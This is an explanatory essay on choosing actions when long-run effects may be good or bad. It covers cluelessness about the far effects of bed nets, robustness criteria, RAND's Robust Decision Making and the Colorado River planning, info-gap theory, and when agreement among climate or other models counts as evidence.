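# Robustness as a guide to action when long-run effects may be good or bad

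## The uncertain sign and what a robustness criterion does

Some actions have effects so far into the future that nobody can say whether they do more good than harm. A person facing such a choice can pick the action that looks best on a single best guess about the world, or use robustness as a guide and look for an action that still looks good under many different guesses. Policy analysts and philosophers have developed versions of this idea, mostly separately.

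The usual example of the problem is a bed net. The Against Malaria Foundation, a British charity, buys and distributes insecticide-treated nets for about $4.50 each. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) cites a 2018 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the nets save the life of a child under five for just under $4,500. That child may live another sixty years. The next generation may be larger because the child has children, or smaller because lower child mortality leads parents to have fewer. Either way, the change in population carries on through later generations. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2020) argued in a talk to students that if humanity has thousands of generations ahead of it, these changes will almost certainly outweigh sixty years of one life. She could not say whether they would be good or bad overall, because she did not know whether nets raise or lower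 future numbers, or whether a larger population would help economic growth, make conflict more likely or raise the risk of human extinction.

Better research on nets does not remove this difficulty. GiveWell's 2012 analysis counted little besides the deaths of young children. By 2020 it also covered non-fatal illness, stillbirths, savings on treatment, lost immunity and insecticide resistance in mosquitoes. For a grant in the Democratic Republic of Congo, GiveWell looked more closely at how well nets prevent malaria, how many children catch it and die of it in particular areas, and how long a net keeps working. All of this work concerns near effects, and Greaves thinks it only slightly moves the boundary between what donors know and what they are clueless about.

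Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the near benefit of a batch of nets is between 0.8 and 1.2 units of value, and the far effects are anywhere between −30 and +30. The total is then between −29.2 and 31.2. If further trials fix the near benefit at exactly 1, the total is between −29 and 31. This range is slightly narrower but still includes zero, so we still don't know the action's sign, meaning whether its total effect is good or bad. Evidence can settle the sign when effects arrive quickly. Thousands of PlayPumps, roundabouts that pumped water as children played on them, went up across rural Africa before people learned that they worked less well than the hand pumps they had replaced. But we can't wait a century to observe the far effects of nets before deciding whether to distribute them.

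### Why the unknown effects do not simply cancel

The sign of an action's effect is relative to a baseline, the alternative the action is compared with. For the nets, the baseline so far has been doing nothing, and a different baseline can change the sign. A credence is a person's degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, that something is true. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

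If the nets have a near benefit of 1 and a far effect of either +30 or −30, and p is the donor's credence that the far effect is good, then their expected value is 1 + 30p − 30(1 − p), or 60p − 29. This is +0.4 at p = 0.49 and −0.2 at p = 0.48. A donor who has no reason to prefer one of those credences to the other therefore can't justify saying that the nets do good.

The unknown far effects of an action do not cancel out in actual outcomes. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), compares them to a random walk. If an action has n independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of n. In expected value, though, the effects sometimes do cancel. Helping an old woman across the road delays a few strangers, changes which children they conceive, and so might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. Walking past her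 might lead to one too, by a parallel route. Neither story is more plausible than the other, so the reasonable credences are equal and the two stories add nothing to the comparison. Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness and thinks them harmless.

Bed nets, by contrast, are a case of what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, in which there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one action would tend to be substantially better than those of the alternative, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh the two sets of reasons. The arguments that the world has too many people rest on different facts and values from the arguments that it has too few, so the reasoning that produced equal credences about the old woman does not apply. A donor could still choose p = 0.5, but would have no more reason to choose it than 0.4 or 0.6.

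Writers disagree about how much this matters. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction and finds even the simple cases troubling. Greaves also gives reasons to be less troubled. She notes that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people manage it without paralysis. She allows that the orthodox answer, settling on some credence and maximising expected value, may be right. The debate was still active in the summer of 2026, when Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, offered up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive critique. The essays they wanted people to answer concern unawareness, the failure even to conceive of possibilities that bear on the choice.

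Mogensen finds the orthodox answer naive. He writes that using one exact probability distribution over the indirect effects of nets "seems to radically understate the depth of our uncertainty". The alternative is to keep every probability assignment that the evidence leaves open. These assignments form the admissible set, also called a representor. If the donor's admissible set contains every p from 0.3 to 0.7, the nets have a range of expected values, from −11 to +13. Decision rules differ considerably in how they handle such a range. Maximality, for instance, permits an action unless some alternative has higher expected value on every assignment in the set.

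Operations researchers arrived at a similar idea through planning reservoirs and flood barriers, which may have to serve for seventy or a hundred years. They call uncertainty deep when the evidence does not support a single probability distribution, or even a full list of possibilities. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) also defines uncertainty as deep when the parties to a decision cannot agree on how the system works or how much its various outcomes matter.

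### The three parts of a robustness criterion

A robustness criterion is a rule that favours actions which do acceptably across many models, values or probability assignments. A model here is a description of how the world works that yields a value for each action. McPhail and colleagues analysed eleven measures that planners use and found that all of them share one structure. Their version of it is more detailed than a general account needs, and it can be reduced to three choices.

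Someone has to choose the set of models. A water utility's models might be combinations of rainfall, demand and cost. The donor's might be rival accounts of the effects of population growth, or the members of the admissible set.

Someone also has to choose how to judge the action on each model. The measure can be the action's value, whether it meets a threshold, such as the city having enough water, or its regret, which is how much worse it does than the best available action on the same model. The choice depends on what the decision-maker fears. McPhail and colleagues suggest a threshold when there is a hard requirement to meet, and regret when the worry is overspending on capacity that turns out to be unnecessary.

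Finally, a criterion needs a rule for combining the results into a verdict. The rule can use only the worst result, average all of them, or count the passes. Much of a criterion's caution comes from this step, because a rule based only on the worst result excludes everything an action might gain under other models. McPhail and colleagues include equal-weight averaging among their robustness measures. Most people use "robustness" more narrowly, but the broader use shows that expected value and its rivals have the same components and differ in how each is specified.

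It helps to examine the parts of a robustness criterion separately, because the same name can refer to different rules. McPhail and colleagues, for example, present Starr's domain criterion, a rule from the 1960s, as the share of futures in which a plan clears a fixed threshold. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, present it as the share of probability assignments on which an action has the highest expected value. These versions use different models and different tests. A steady, mediocre plan might clear the threshold in every future but have the highest expected value on no probability assignment, so it would rank first under McPhail and colleagues' version and last under Mogensen and Thorstad's.

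### Four things called robust

The word "robust" itself covers at least four things in this literature:

- A judgment that would survive more information. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, a 2014 essay by Holden Karnofsky, robustness is roughly the odds that a view would stay the same if the person holding it had more facts, more perspectives or more intelligence.
- An action that does acceptably in many futures. This is the usual meaning among analysts at RAND, the American policy research institute, who look for plans with small regret across a wide range of plausible futures.
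- A verdict shared by many probability assignments. Here, as Mogensen and Thorstad explain, one asks whether the action's expected performance is acceptable on each distribution that fits the evidence.
- A verdict shared by many moral views. The RAND analysts also want a plan to do well under different measures of value, a requirement that Mogensen and Thorstad mention and then set aside for simplicity.

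An action can be robust in one of these ways and fragile in another. A donor can be sure that nets prevent malaria, and a great deal of further research would not overturn that judgment, yet the overall verdict on nets still changes between p = 0.48 and p = 0.49. Similarly, a plan might gain 1 unit in ninety-nine futures out of a hundred and lose 1,000 in the other. It does well in nearly every future, but its expected value is positive only if the bad future has a probability below about one in a thousand. Two people can also agree on every probability about future population and still disagree morally about whether an extra happy person makes the world better. Readers therefore learn little from the claim that a project is "robustly good" unless they are told what was varied.

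### One table for all the rules

The table below uses invented numbers to make arguments about these criteria easier to follow. It compares three actions, A, B and C, with a baseline of doing nothing. Each entry is the expected value of an action under one of four models, in arbitrary units. Each model includes its own probabilities, so the remaining uncertainty is about which model to believe.

| Action | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | Equal-weight average |
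|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 12 | 0 | −36 | 6 |
| B | 15 | 8 | 5 | −6 | 5.5 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A is the ambitious option, very good if M1 is right and very bad if M4 is. B follows the same pattern, but with less at stake. C does a little good whichever model is right. Someone who weights the four models equally gets (48 + 12 + 0 − 36) / 4 = 6 for A, against 5.5 for B and 1.25 for C, and chooses A.

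A leads B only narrowly. If M4 gets more weight and the other three models share the rest equally, B overtakes A once M4's weight passes about 26 per cent, and A's expected value turns negative at about 36 per cent. Equal weighting also depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities, an old difficulty for any rule that treats unknown cases alike. If the analyst notices that M4 comes in two variants with the same payoffs and lists them as two models, each of the five models gets a weight of one fifth. A's expected value then falls to −2.4, below B's 3.2, even though nothing about the world has changed.

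C beats doing nothing on all four models, so no rule that rewards higher payoffs can rank C below doing nothing. But A is ahead of B on M1 and M2 and behind on M3 and M4, so their order depends on the rule. McPhail and colleagues found more generally that measures of robustness agree when one option is consistently ahead and tend to disagree when the leading option changes from one scenario to the next.

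The same entries also give each action's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available action on a given model. On M1 the best action is A, at 48, and B yields 15, so B's regret is 48 − 15 = 33, even though B does a fair amount of good there. Later sections apply other rules to these four rows, and A, B and C each come first under at least one of them.

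## Robust Decision Making, a method for testing plans against many futures

Robust Decision Making (RDM) tests plans against large numbers of simulated futures to find out when the plans fail. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed it around the turn of the millennium, and planners have used it mostly for water and climate policy. Lempert (2025) writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that its purpose is "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions".

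The method grew out of an argument at RAND over computer simulations of combat. In April 1982 Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands and a British task force set sail for the South Atlantic. Everyone knew which forces each side had, and there was time for an analysis before the fighting, so sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations were for insight and not for prediction. The sceptics wondered how useful insight could be if it came from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

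In 1993 Steve Bankes, also at RAND, argued that a model nobody can validate is still useful for working out what follows from many different sets of assumptions, without favouring any of them. He called this exploratory modelling, and RDM is built on it. By contrast, a model that gathers the known facts into a single stand-in for the real system is useful only if someone can validate it.

### The procedure

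In Robust Decision Making (RDM), analysts start with a plan, look for the futures in which it fails, and only then ask whether those futures are likely enough to worry about. Policy analysis usually starts with a forecast instead. Experts settle on the probabilities, and analysts then work out which plan does best given those probabilities. Anyone who dislikes the plan can dispute the forecast, often with good reason when uncertainty is deep. With RDM, people who disagree about the probabilities can still agree on which futures would make a plan fail.

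The work goes roughly as follows:

1. The people making the decision list their goals, the plans they are considering, the factors they cannot control and the measures by which they will judge the results.
2. Analysts build a computer simulation that turns a plan and a set of assumptions into a result.
3. They set a plausible range for each uncertain input and throw out combinations that contradict the data.
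4. They run every plan on hundreds or thousands of the remaining combinations. Each combination is one future.
5. They search the results for the conditions under which a plan misses its goals. This step is called scenario discovery.
6. They revise the plan to cope with those conditions, or think of a new one, and run everything again.

Scenario discovery is needed because a list of several thousand failures is hard to use. A common algorithm for it, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with the full range of every input and repeatedly trims off a thin slice that contains few failures, leaving a region in which the plan usually fails. Suppose a plan fails in 2,000 of 10,000 futures, and the algorithm finds a region of 1,800 futures, 1,500 of them failures. The region's coverage, the share of all failures it contains, is 1,500/2,000, or 75 per cent. Its density, the share of its own futures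 that are failures, is 1,500/1,800, or about 83 per cent. More trimming would usually raise the density and lower the coverage. Analysts also want a region they can describe with two or three inputs, so that people can discuss it in a meeting.

The analysts decided how many futures to draw from each part of the range, so none of these percentages is a probability. The plan in the example fails in 20 per cent of the futures, but this doesn't mean that it has a 20 per cent chance of failing.

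The revised plan is often adaptive. It names signposts, which are measurements for managers to watch, and triggers, which are the levels at which they will act. In the four-model table in the previous section, action A loses value only on M4, so an RDM analyst would try to find out how M4 differs from the other models and whether an early sign of it could prompt a switch away from A. If switching halved the loss on M4, from −36 to −18, and left the other models' values unchanged, the equal-weight average would rise from 6 to 10.5, which is higher than the average for any of the three original actions. This gain depends on the sign appearing while there is still time to switch.

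RDM is meant to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to think about. It "does not determine the best strategy", as Lempert and three colleagues wrote in 2006 in a passage that Mogensen and Thorstad quote. Its developers still recommend choosing plans that do well enough across a wide range of futures, a rule known as robust satisficing, which a later section examines.

### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

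*Carrots and sticks for new technology* (Robalino and Lempert, 2000) is an early study that shows how the steps fit together. It compared three climate policies: a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-emission energy technology, and both together. In economic theory, the tax is the better policy unless markets fail in some way, but politicians tend to like subsidies. Robalino and Lempert wanted to know when the subsidy was worth adding to the tax.

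They used an agent-based model, a simulation of many separate decision-makers whose choices add up to an overall result. Each agent is a producer that needs energy and chooses among high-emission technology such as coal, medium-emission technology such as gas, and low-emission technology such as renewables or new nuclear plants. Low-emission technology initially costs about twice as much as the others. Agents don't know how well a new technology will suit them, so they ask agents who have tried it. As more agents adopt it, others have more experience to draw on and the price may fall. Early adopters therefore help everyone else but aren't rewarded for it, which is the kind of market failure that could justify a subsidy.

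The model has more than 40 parameters, and nobody knew the right value for many of them. Robalino and Lempert took ranges from published estimates where they could. They also required the model to reproduce the energy market and carbon emissions of 1995, and they ruled out any future in which a new technology went from 1 to 50 per cent of the market in under 20 years, though even 20 years would be faster than the historical record for energy. A computer search found 1,611 combinations of parameters that met these conditions. Although all of these futures matched the 1995 data, their annual carbon emissions over the twenty-first century ranged from about 1 gigatonne to more than 30.

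The policies were adaptive. The tax began at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5 per cent a year, but dropped back to $100 if the world economy shrank. The subsidy covered 40 per cent of the cost of low-emission technology. It ended permanently once that technology had half the market, or after 15 years if the technology's share was still below a fifth.

Robalino and Lempert next used the 1,611 combinations to estimate which parameters most influenced the market share of low-emission technology in 2045. They picked out four: how quickly costs fall with use, how much agents learn from one another, how strongly agents dislike risk, and how much their preferences differ. They added a fifth parameter for the damage from climate change. They then ran the policies on a grid of values for these five, holding the other parameters at their averages, and compared the policies by regret, measured in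 world economic output from 1995 to 2045.

The tax alone did best when falling costs, learning and differences in preference were all small, as standard economics would suggest. When these effects were more than negligible, the combined policy did better and made output less variable. The subsidy alone was never a serious option. Differences in preference help the combined policy because some agents are already keen on the new technology. The subsidy gets these agents to buy it, and their experience and the lower prices bring in others.

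The combined policy was better when agents disliked risk very little or very much, and the tax was better when their dislike was moderate. If agents hardly mind risk, the technology will spread anyway, and a subsidy speeds it up cheaply. If they mind it a great deal, a few bad early experiences can stall the technology for years, so an expensive subsidy may be worth paying to get it started.

Robalino and Lempert introduced probabilities only after this analysis, when they asked what a policymaker would have to believe to prefer one policy to the other. They found that a probability of about one third that the wider benefits of early adoption were important was enough to favour the combined policy. They could compare some of the required beliefs with real data. If agents were varied and disliked risk, the subsidy was justified even when costs fell with use at only about a sixth of the rate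 estimated for gas turbines. They had no such check on the learning parameter, and they thought their assumption that agents question one another at random was almost certainly a poor one.

The main comparison had varied only five inputs, so they finished by searching about 5,000 combinations across the full range for counterexamples. They found that the tax alone also won when there was no learning, when there was a little learning but all agents had the same preferences, and when energy costs had no effect on economic growth. The learning cases fit the original finding. The energy-cost case is more interesting because the main comparison had held that input fixed, so they would have missed it without this last search. At some other points, chance variation between runs was too large for them to tell which policy was better.

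### The Colorado River

One of the most extensive uses of RDM in real planning began in 2010, when seven American states and the federal Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the large dams on the Colorado River, set out to learn whether the river could meet demand until 2060. Nearly 40 million people get water or power from it. Analysts combined many possible river flows with six demand scenarios and two scenarios for operating the dams, which gave 23,508 futures. They then simulated the river and 12 reservoirs month by month in each future.

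One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. Scenario discovery identified two conditions that together put this goal at risk under the existing rules: a long-run average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. (An acre-foot is the water that covers an acre to a depth of one foot.) The historical record already included such conditions, so nobody could attribute the problem to pessimistic climate models.

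The participants then assembled packages of measures, including conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. In the simulation, managers added the next measure whenever reservoir levels or recent flows fell below a trigger. In futures with declining flows, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package designed around environmental goals cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion and protected the lake less well. With some packages, managers still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest, and in many plausible futures no package was enough. The states started with the measures that carried the least regret.

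The Bureau has since used a similar approach to replace the operating rules for Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the river's other main reservoir, which expire in 2026. In its *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), the Bureau judges the old rules, adopted in 2007, "not robust enough". It compared possible replacements on 400 sequences of future river flow. According to its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), which accompanied the draft in January, half came from three existing collections, based on recent flows, climate models and a continued drying trend. An algorithm chose the other 200 to be as different as possible from those already in the set. An abstract from RiverWare, the modelling software used for the simulation, also gives a total of 400 for the final study.

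Average flow in these sequences ranges from about 8 million to 20 million acre-feet a year. The actual average was 14.6 million from 1906 to 2024, and 12.4 million from 2000 to 2024. The analysts did not assign probabilities to the sequences because, as the Bureau of Reclamation explains in another appendix, scientists have not agreed on how to do so.

They did have to decide what counted as plausible. One collection contained 5,600 sequences, and they excluded 996 of them as too wet before choosing any. Excluding them may well have been right, but it changes the share of futures in which any given plan succeeds. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) quotes critics who complained that the Bureau's estimates of future flow were still too high because they did not allow for the scarcity that climate change will bring.

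The analysis didn't produce an agreement either. It could show when each plan fails, but not settle who should take less water, and after four years of consultation the seven states still hadn't agreed on long-term rules. The federal government had intended to adopt rules that would last about 20 years. It instead chose a ten-year framework within which it will set shorter-term rules. The U.S. Department of the Interior announced the decision on 21 August 2026, along with the first guidelines, which cover 2027 and 2028 (*Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, 2026). Keeping the rules open to revision is in the spirit of RDM, though here the lack of a deal was a large part of the reason.

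### Info-gap theory

The main method related to RDM is info-gap theory, developed by Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel. RDM analysts choose futures from across the whole plausible range, whereas Ben-Haim starts from a best estimate and works outwards to find how wrong it can be before a plan's result becomes unacceptable.

The user supplies a best estimate, a measure of distance from it, and the lowest result r that they would accept. Let U(h) be the set of all values within distance h of the estimate, and let R(q, u) be the result of plan q if the true value is u. The robustness of the plan is then

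ĥ(q, r) = max { h : R(q, u) ≥ r for every u in U(h) }.

A plan's robustness is the largest error in the estimate that would still leave the plan sure to produce a satisfactory outcome. The user picks the most robust plan. Ben-Haim and two co-authors, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote, call this "maximizing the robustness to uncertainty of a satisfactory outcome".

The four-model table can serve as an example, with equal weights as the best estimate, so that M4 has an estimated weight of 25 per cent. Its true weight, w, may be higher or lower, and the other three models share the rest equally. The expected value is then 20 − 56w for A, about 9.3 − 15.3w for B, and about 1.3 − 0.3w for C. The table below gives the error in w, in percentage points, that each action can tolerate.

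| Lowest acceptable expected value | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 36 | 75 (never fails) |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | fails at the estimate |
| 5.6 | 0.7 | fails at the estimate | fails at the estimate |

Someone who only wants to avoid an expected loss should choose C. Someone who needs at least 3 units should choose B, and someone who insists on 5.6 has to choose A and hope that the estimate is almost exactly right. The choice depends on how much the user demands, so info-gap theory doesn't recommend caution as such. The user has to decide how much to demand on grounds outside the theory.

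Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher at the University of Melbourne, has objected for years that info-gap theory ranks plans by how they perform close to the best estimate, although Ben-Haim offers it for severe uncertainty, where that estimate may be little better than a guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best estimate of a river's average flow is 13 million acre-feet a year and the plausible range is 8 million to 20 million. One plan works only if the flow is between 11 million and 15 million. Another works everywhere in the range except between 12 million and 12.5 million. The first plan still works if the estimate is wrong by up to 2 million in either direction, but the second can fail if it is wrong by just half a million. Info-gap theory therefore ranks the first plan higher, even though it fails over two thirds of the range and the second fails over about 4 per cent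 of it.

Ben-Haim and other defenders reply that the distance h has no upper limit, so the analysis is not confined to the neighbourhood of the estimate. They add that the estimate, however poor, is the best information available and should be used. The point about h is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because the user stops widening the set at a plan's first failure, and nothing beyond that failure affects the ranking. The point about using the estimate is better, but its strength depends on how the estimate was obtained. An engineer with a measured load and an uncertain margin of error has good reason to start from the measurement. A donor who picked p = 0.5 for the far effects of bed nets because no other number seemed better has no such reason, and starting from 0.4 could give a different ranking.

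### Whether RDM improves decisions

Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that empirical tests were needed to determine whether RDM leads to better decisions than traditional methods. Some laboratory experiments and field studies have been done since, but Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the ones they know of examine how decision-makers use the tools and what they think of them. None tracks the decisions' long-run results, and none could have done so yet, because the tools are recent and the plans are meant to work over long periods.

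There is more evidence about how the method performs in simulations. *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) compares three later versions of RDM on a standard test problem, in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a shallow lake that may change permanently if it takes in too much. In the first version, analysts look for the best plans in a single reference scenario and then test how robust those plans are. In the second, they repeat the search for several scenarios, chosen because the first plans did badly in them. In the third, they search for robust plans from the start.

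The earlier robustness was included in the search, the more robust the resulting plans were, but the worse they did in the individual reference scenarios. Planners call this loss the price of robustness. Letting the town adjust its pollution over time made plans more robust but didn't reduce this loss. These results are some reassurance that the method finds plans that are robust in the simulation, but they can't show that those plans will be robust outside it.

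Defenders of RDM could point to the ample evidence that ordinary forecasting does poorly under deep uncertainty. But Mogensen and Thorstad argue that this evidence equally supports any other alternative to forecasting, including ones that nobody has invented yet. They also consider the argument that, given what we know of human psychology, RDM is the kind of method that ought to work. They reply that we know very little about which ways of deciding turn out well over long periods, and that if we knew more, our uncertainty wouldn't be so deep. They conclude that the appeal of robust satisficing has to rest mainly on its plausibility as a principle, though they leave room for indirect evidence.

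This claim seems right for the very long run but somewhat too strong for reservoirs. A water agency will find out within a few decades whether its triggers worked. It won't know how a different method would have done on the same river over the same years, but if its plan was bad, it can learn that and change it.

### What the very long run lacks

RDM needs a simulation that scores outcomes and a way to bound its inputs. Robalino and Lempert scored outcomes by world output up to 2045, and they could rule out any combination of inputs that gave wrong results for 1995. The Colorado River analysts had more than a century of flow records, and reconstructions reaching back to a severe drought in the late sixteenth century.

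A donor who wants to know the far effects of bed nets has nothing comparable. The donor could easily write a program that follows the human population for thousands of generations, but could not check its equation for how population size affects the risk of extinction, because there is no record of past human extinctions. To score the outcomes, the donor would also have to take a side in the moral dispute over population size. The donor could not adapt the plan later either, because the signposts would appear centuries after the nets had worn out. If the far effect could be anywhere between −30 and +30, a million runs would include both good and bad totals, in proportions that depend on how the analyst chose to sample the range.

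## When agreement among models is evidence

A donor who cannot check any one model of the far future can still build several and see whether they support the same action. Robustness criteria favour actions on which the models agree. But if all the models may be wrong, it isn't obvious why their agreement is evidence that the action is good.

### Independent lies

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, pointed out that a faithful model of a living system might need a hundred simultaneous equations, with many parameters that would each take a lifetime to measure. Biologists therefore simplify their models, but then they can't always tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If all the models give similar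 results, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

One result that passed his test was that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wide range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two habitats, another with a continuous range of environments, and a third that included genetics, which the other two ignored. A result that failed was that populations able to grow faster end up smaller on average. It follows from the standard equation for population growth, but adding a term for predators that take a fixed share of the population can reverse it.

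The philosopher Michael Weisberg gives another example in *Robustness Analysis* (2005). In the simplest model of predators and prey, the average number of predators is r/a and the average number of prey is m/(ab). Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is the rate of capture and b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that harms both species lowers r and raises m, so on average there are fewer predators and more prey. The model produces population cycles that go on forever. If the habitat can support only a limited number of prey, the endless cycles disappear but the pesticide result remains. That result also holds if each predator can eat only a limited amount.

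In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement among models proves a shared result true only if we know that at least one of the models is true. If we know that all of them are false, or don't know whether any is true, their agreement proves nothing, because false models can share a false consequence. Modellers are nearly always in one of these last two positions.

In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins answered that a model can be partly true. Each of his models combines a common core, C, with its own simplification, V. If C implies a result when combined with V₁, with V₂ and with every other admissible V, then C implies the result by itself. This answers the objection well, but it makes the claim for agreement more modest, because agreement shows only that the result follows from the core. We still need evidence that the core is true. Weisberg similarly holds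 that comparing models identifies robust theorems but doesn't confirm them. Confirmation comes from evidence that equations of this type can describe real populations, which biologists have from watching real populations grow.

### The arithmetic of independence

Agreement among models may make a conclusion more probable without proving it. Suppose nine models each predict whether an action's overall effect is good or bad, and each is right 60 per cent of the time in either case. Someone who starts with even odds and sees one favourable prediction should move to odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1, that the effect is good. If the models are independent, each further favourable prediction multiplies the odds by 1.5, so nine give 1.5⁹, or about 38 to 1. If the nine are copies of one model, the other eight add no evidence and the odds stay at 1.5 to 1. Six favourable and three unfavourable predictions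 from independent models give 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1.

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, opens with the philosopher Charles Peirce's view that reasoning should resemble a cable of many slender fibres, not a chain. Wimsatt calculates that if each of n independent methods is wrong with probability p, all of them are wrong with probability pⁿ. Before anyone runs the nine models, the chance that all of them will be wrong is therefore 0.4⁹, or about 1 in 3,800. The chance that they are wrong once they have agreed is different, because nine correct verdicts are also unlikely, at about 1 in 99. Dividing 1/99 by 1/3,800 gives the 38 to 1.

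Weak, independent models rarely all agree, so even a small chance that their agreement has a common cause makes it much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a shared assumption makes all nine verdicts right or all nine wrong, and that otherwise the models are independent. Nine favourable verdicts then give odds of only about 3.8 to 1. If the chance of a shared assumption is 10 per cent, the odds are about 1.7 to 1, barely better than for a single model.

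A similar limit applies to averaged estimates. Let n models each estimate an action's value with error variance s², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of the summed errors contains n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of r·s². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n = r·s² + (1 − r)s²/n.

Adding models shrinks only the last term, so when r is positive, the variance never falls below r·s². A set of n correlated models reduces the variance as much as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones would.

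| Correlation between errors | Worth of 9 models | Worth of 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, ninety-one extra models add about as much as a fifth of one independent model.

### Ruling out rival explanations

Scientists often learn from evidence that is far from independent. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, describes how the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water in 1827. Brown then tried pollen from other plants and powdered minerals, and they all moved too. These experiments were so similar that a fault in one would probably have been a fault in the others. They were still useful because the other pollen ruled out the unusual shape of the first grains as the cause, and the minerals ruled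 out a life force. On Schupbach's account, a new test adds support if the favoured explanation predicts the same result again and a rival not yet ruled out predicts a different one.

This suggests that we should ask which explanation of the models' agreement each new model has ruled out, rather than how many models agree. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, doubts that the account carries over to most comparisons of models. Moving molecules explain why grains jiggle, but a policy's success in the world explains its success in a simulation only if we also assume that the simulation tracks the world.

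Harris compares models to people whom a detective questions about a murder. In Room A, at most one person saw it, and the rest can only guess. If they all name the same suspect without colluding, the detective should become more confident, because the witness, if there is one, also named him. In Room B, either everybody saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all promised to give the same answer, so the detective learns nothing after the first answer. Harris objects that Schupbach's conditions fail in both rooms, even though agreement is evidence in Room A. In practice, it is hard to tell which room a set of models resembles.

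### Climate models and their relatives

Climate scientists have studied this more closely than most, because they routinely average the output of models from many institutes. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by the temperature and rainfall patterns they produced. They found strong similarities between models from the same institution, between models that shared a version of the same atmospheric component, and between successive versions of one model. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5*, found that the next generation of models agreed better with observations, but most were still closely tied to their predecessors and some shared ideas and code with other models.

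Models from different countries can be related. *ClimateSet* (2023), which describes a collection of climate-model data, notes that ACCESS-CM2, an Australian model, uses the same atmospheric model as Britain's HadGEM3. It also notes that some models contribute up to 97 runs and others only one, so pooling the runs without weighting them heavily favours the models with the most runs. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma and colleagues, 2022) reports that results became more dependent on one another in the latest generation of models, partly because single models contributed more runs.

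Ignoring what models have in common is likely to lead to overconfidence. *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (2009) argues that the spread of an earlier set of models probably understated the real uncertainty, because the models shared defects. Their developers had also tuned them to reproduce the past climate, so a good fit to the past was weak evidence about the future. *Combining interdependent climate model outputs in CMIP5* (2020) reports a test on 50 sets of artificial data for which the true values were known. Ignoring the dependence between models left the central estimates about as accurate but made the ranges of uncertainty much too narrow.

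In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker examined several arguments for trusting agreement among climate models. She found that none of them shows that an interesting prediction is likely to be true when today's models agree on it, or even that scientists should become significantly more confident in it.

In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, Dethier replies that agreement can be strong evidence when the possible answers exclude each other. The models' agreement that warming will fall between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees can't show that this range is better than 1 to 5 degrees, since they agree on that too. But it can help decide whether the true value is inside or outside the range. Dethier imagines ten models, each 1.5 times as likely to support a hypothesis if it is true as if it is false. If the models were independent, their agreement would multiply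 the odds of the hypothesis by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the clustering of their answers is also explained five times as well by the hypothesis being false as by its being true, the factor drops to 58/5, or about 12. That still takes someone from even odds to more than 90 per cent confidence.

Dethier considers these assumptions too pessimistic, if anything. But the penalty of five may be too small, since in the nine-model example a 1 per cent chance of a decisive shared assumption reduced the odds by a factor of ten. Dethier's better argument is that researchers have repeatedly compared climate models with observations, and would probably have noticed if the models tended to agree on falsehoods. They have found that models usually differ more when they are wrong.

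### Combining forecasts

Forecasters have tested agreement and averaging against outcomes for decades, and averaging does well. In a 2001 review of 30 comparisons, J. Scott Armstrong found that an equal-weight average had about 12.5 per cent less error than the typical forecast it included. In the M4 competition of 2018, entrants forecast 100,000 series of economic, business and other data, and 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of other methods. Equal weights often do about as well as weights estimated from past performance, because a short record is a poor guide to which forecasts should get more weight.

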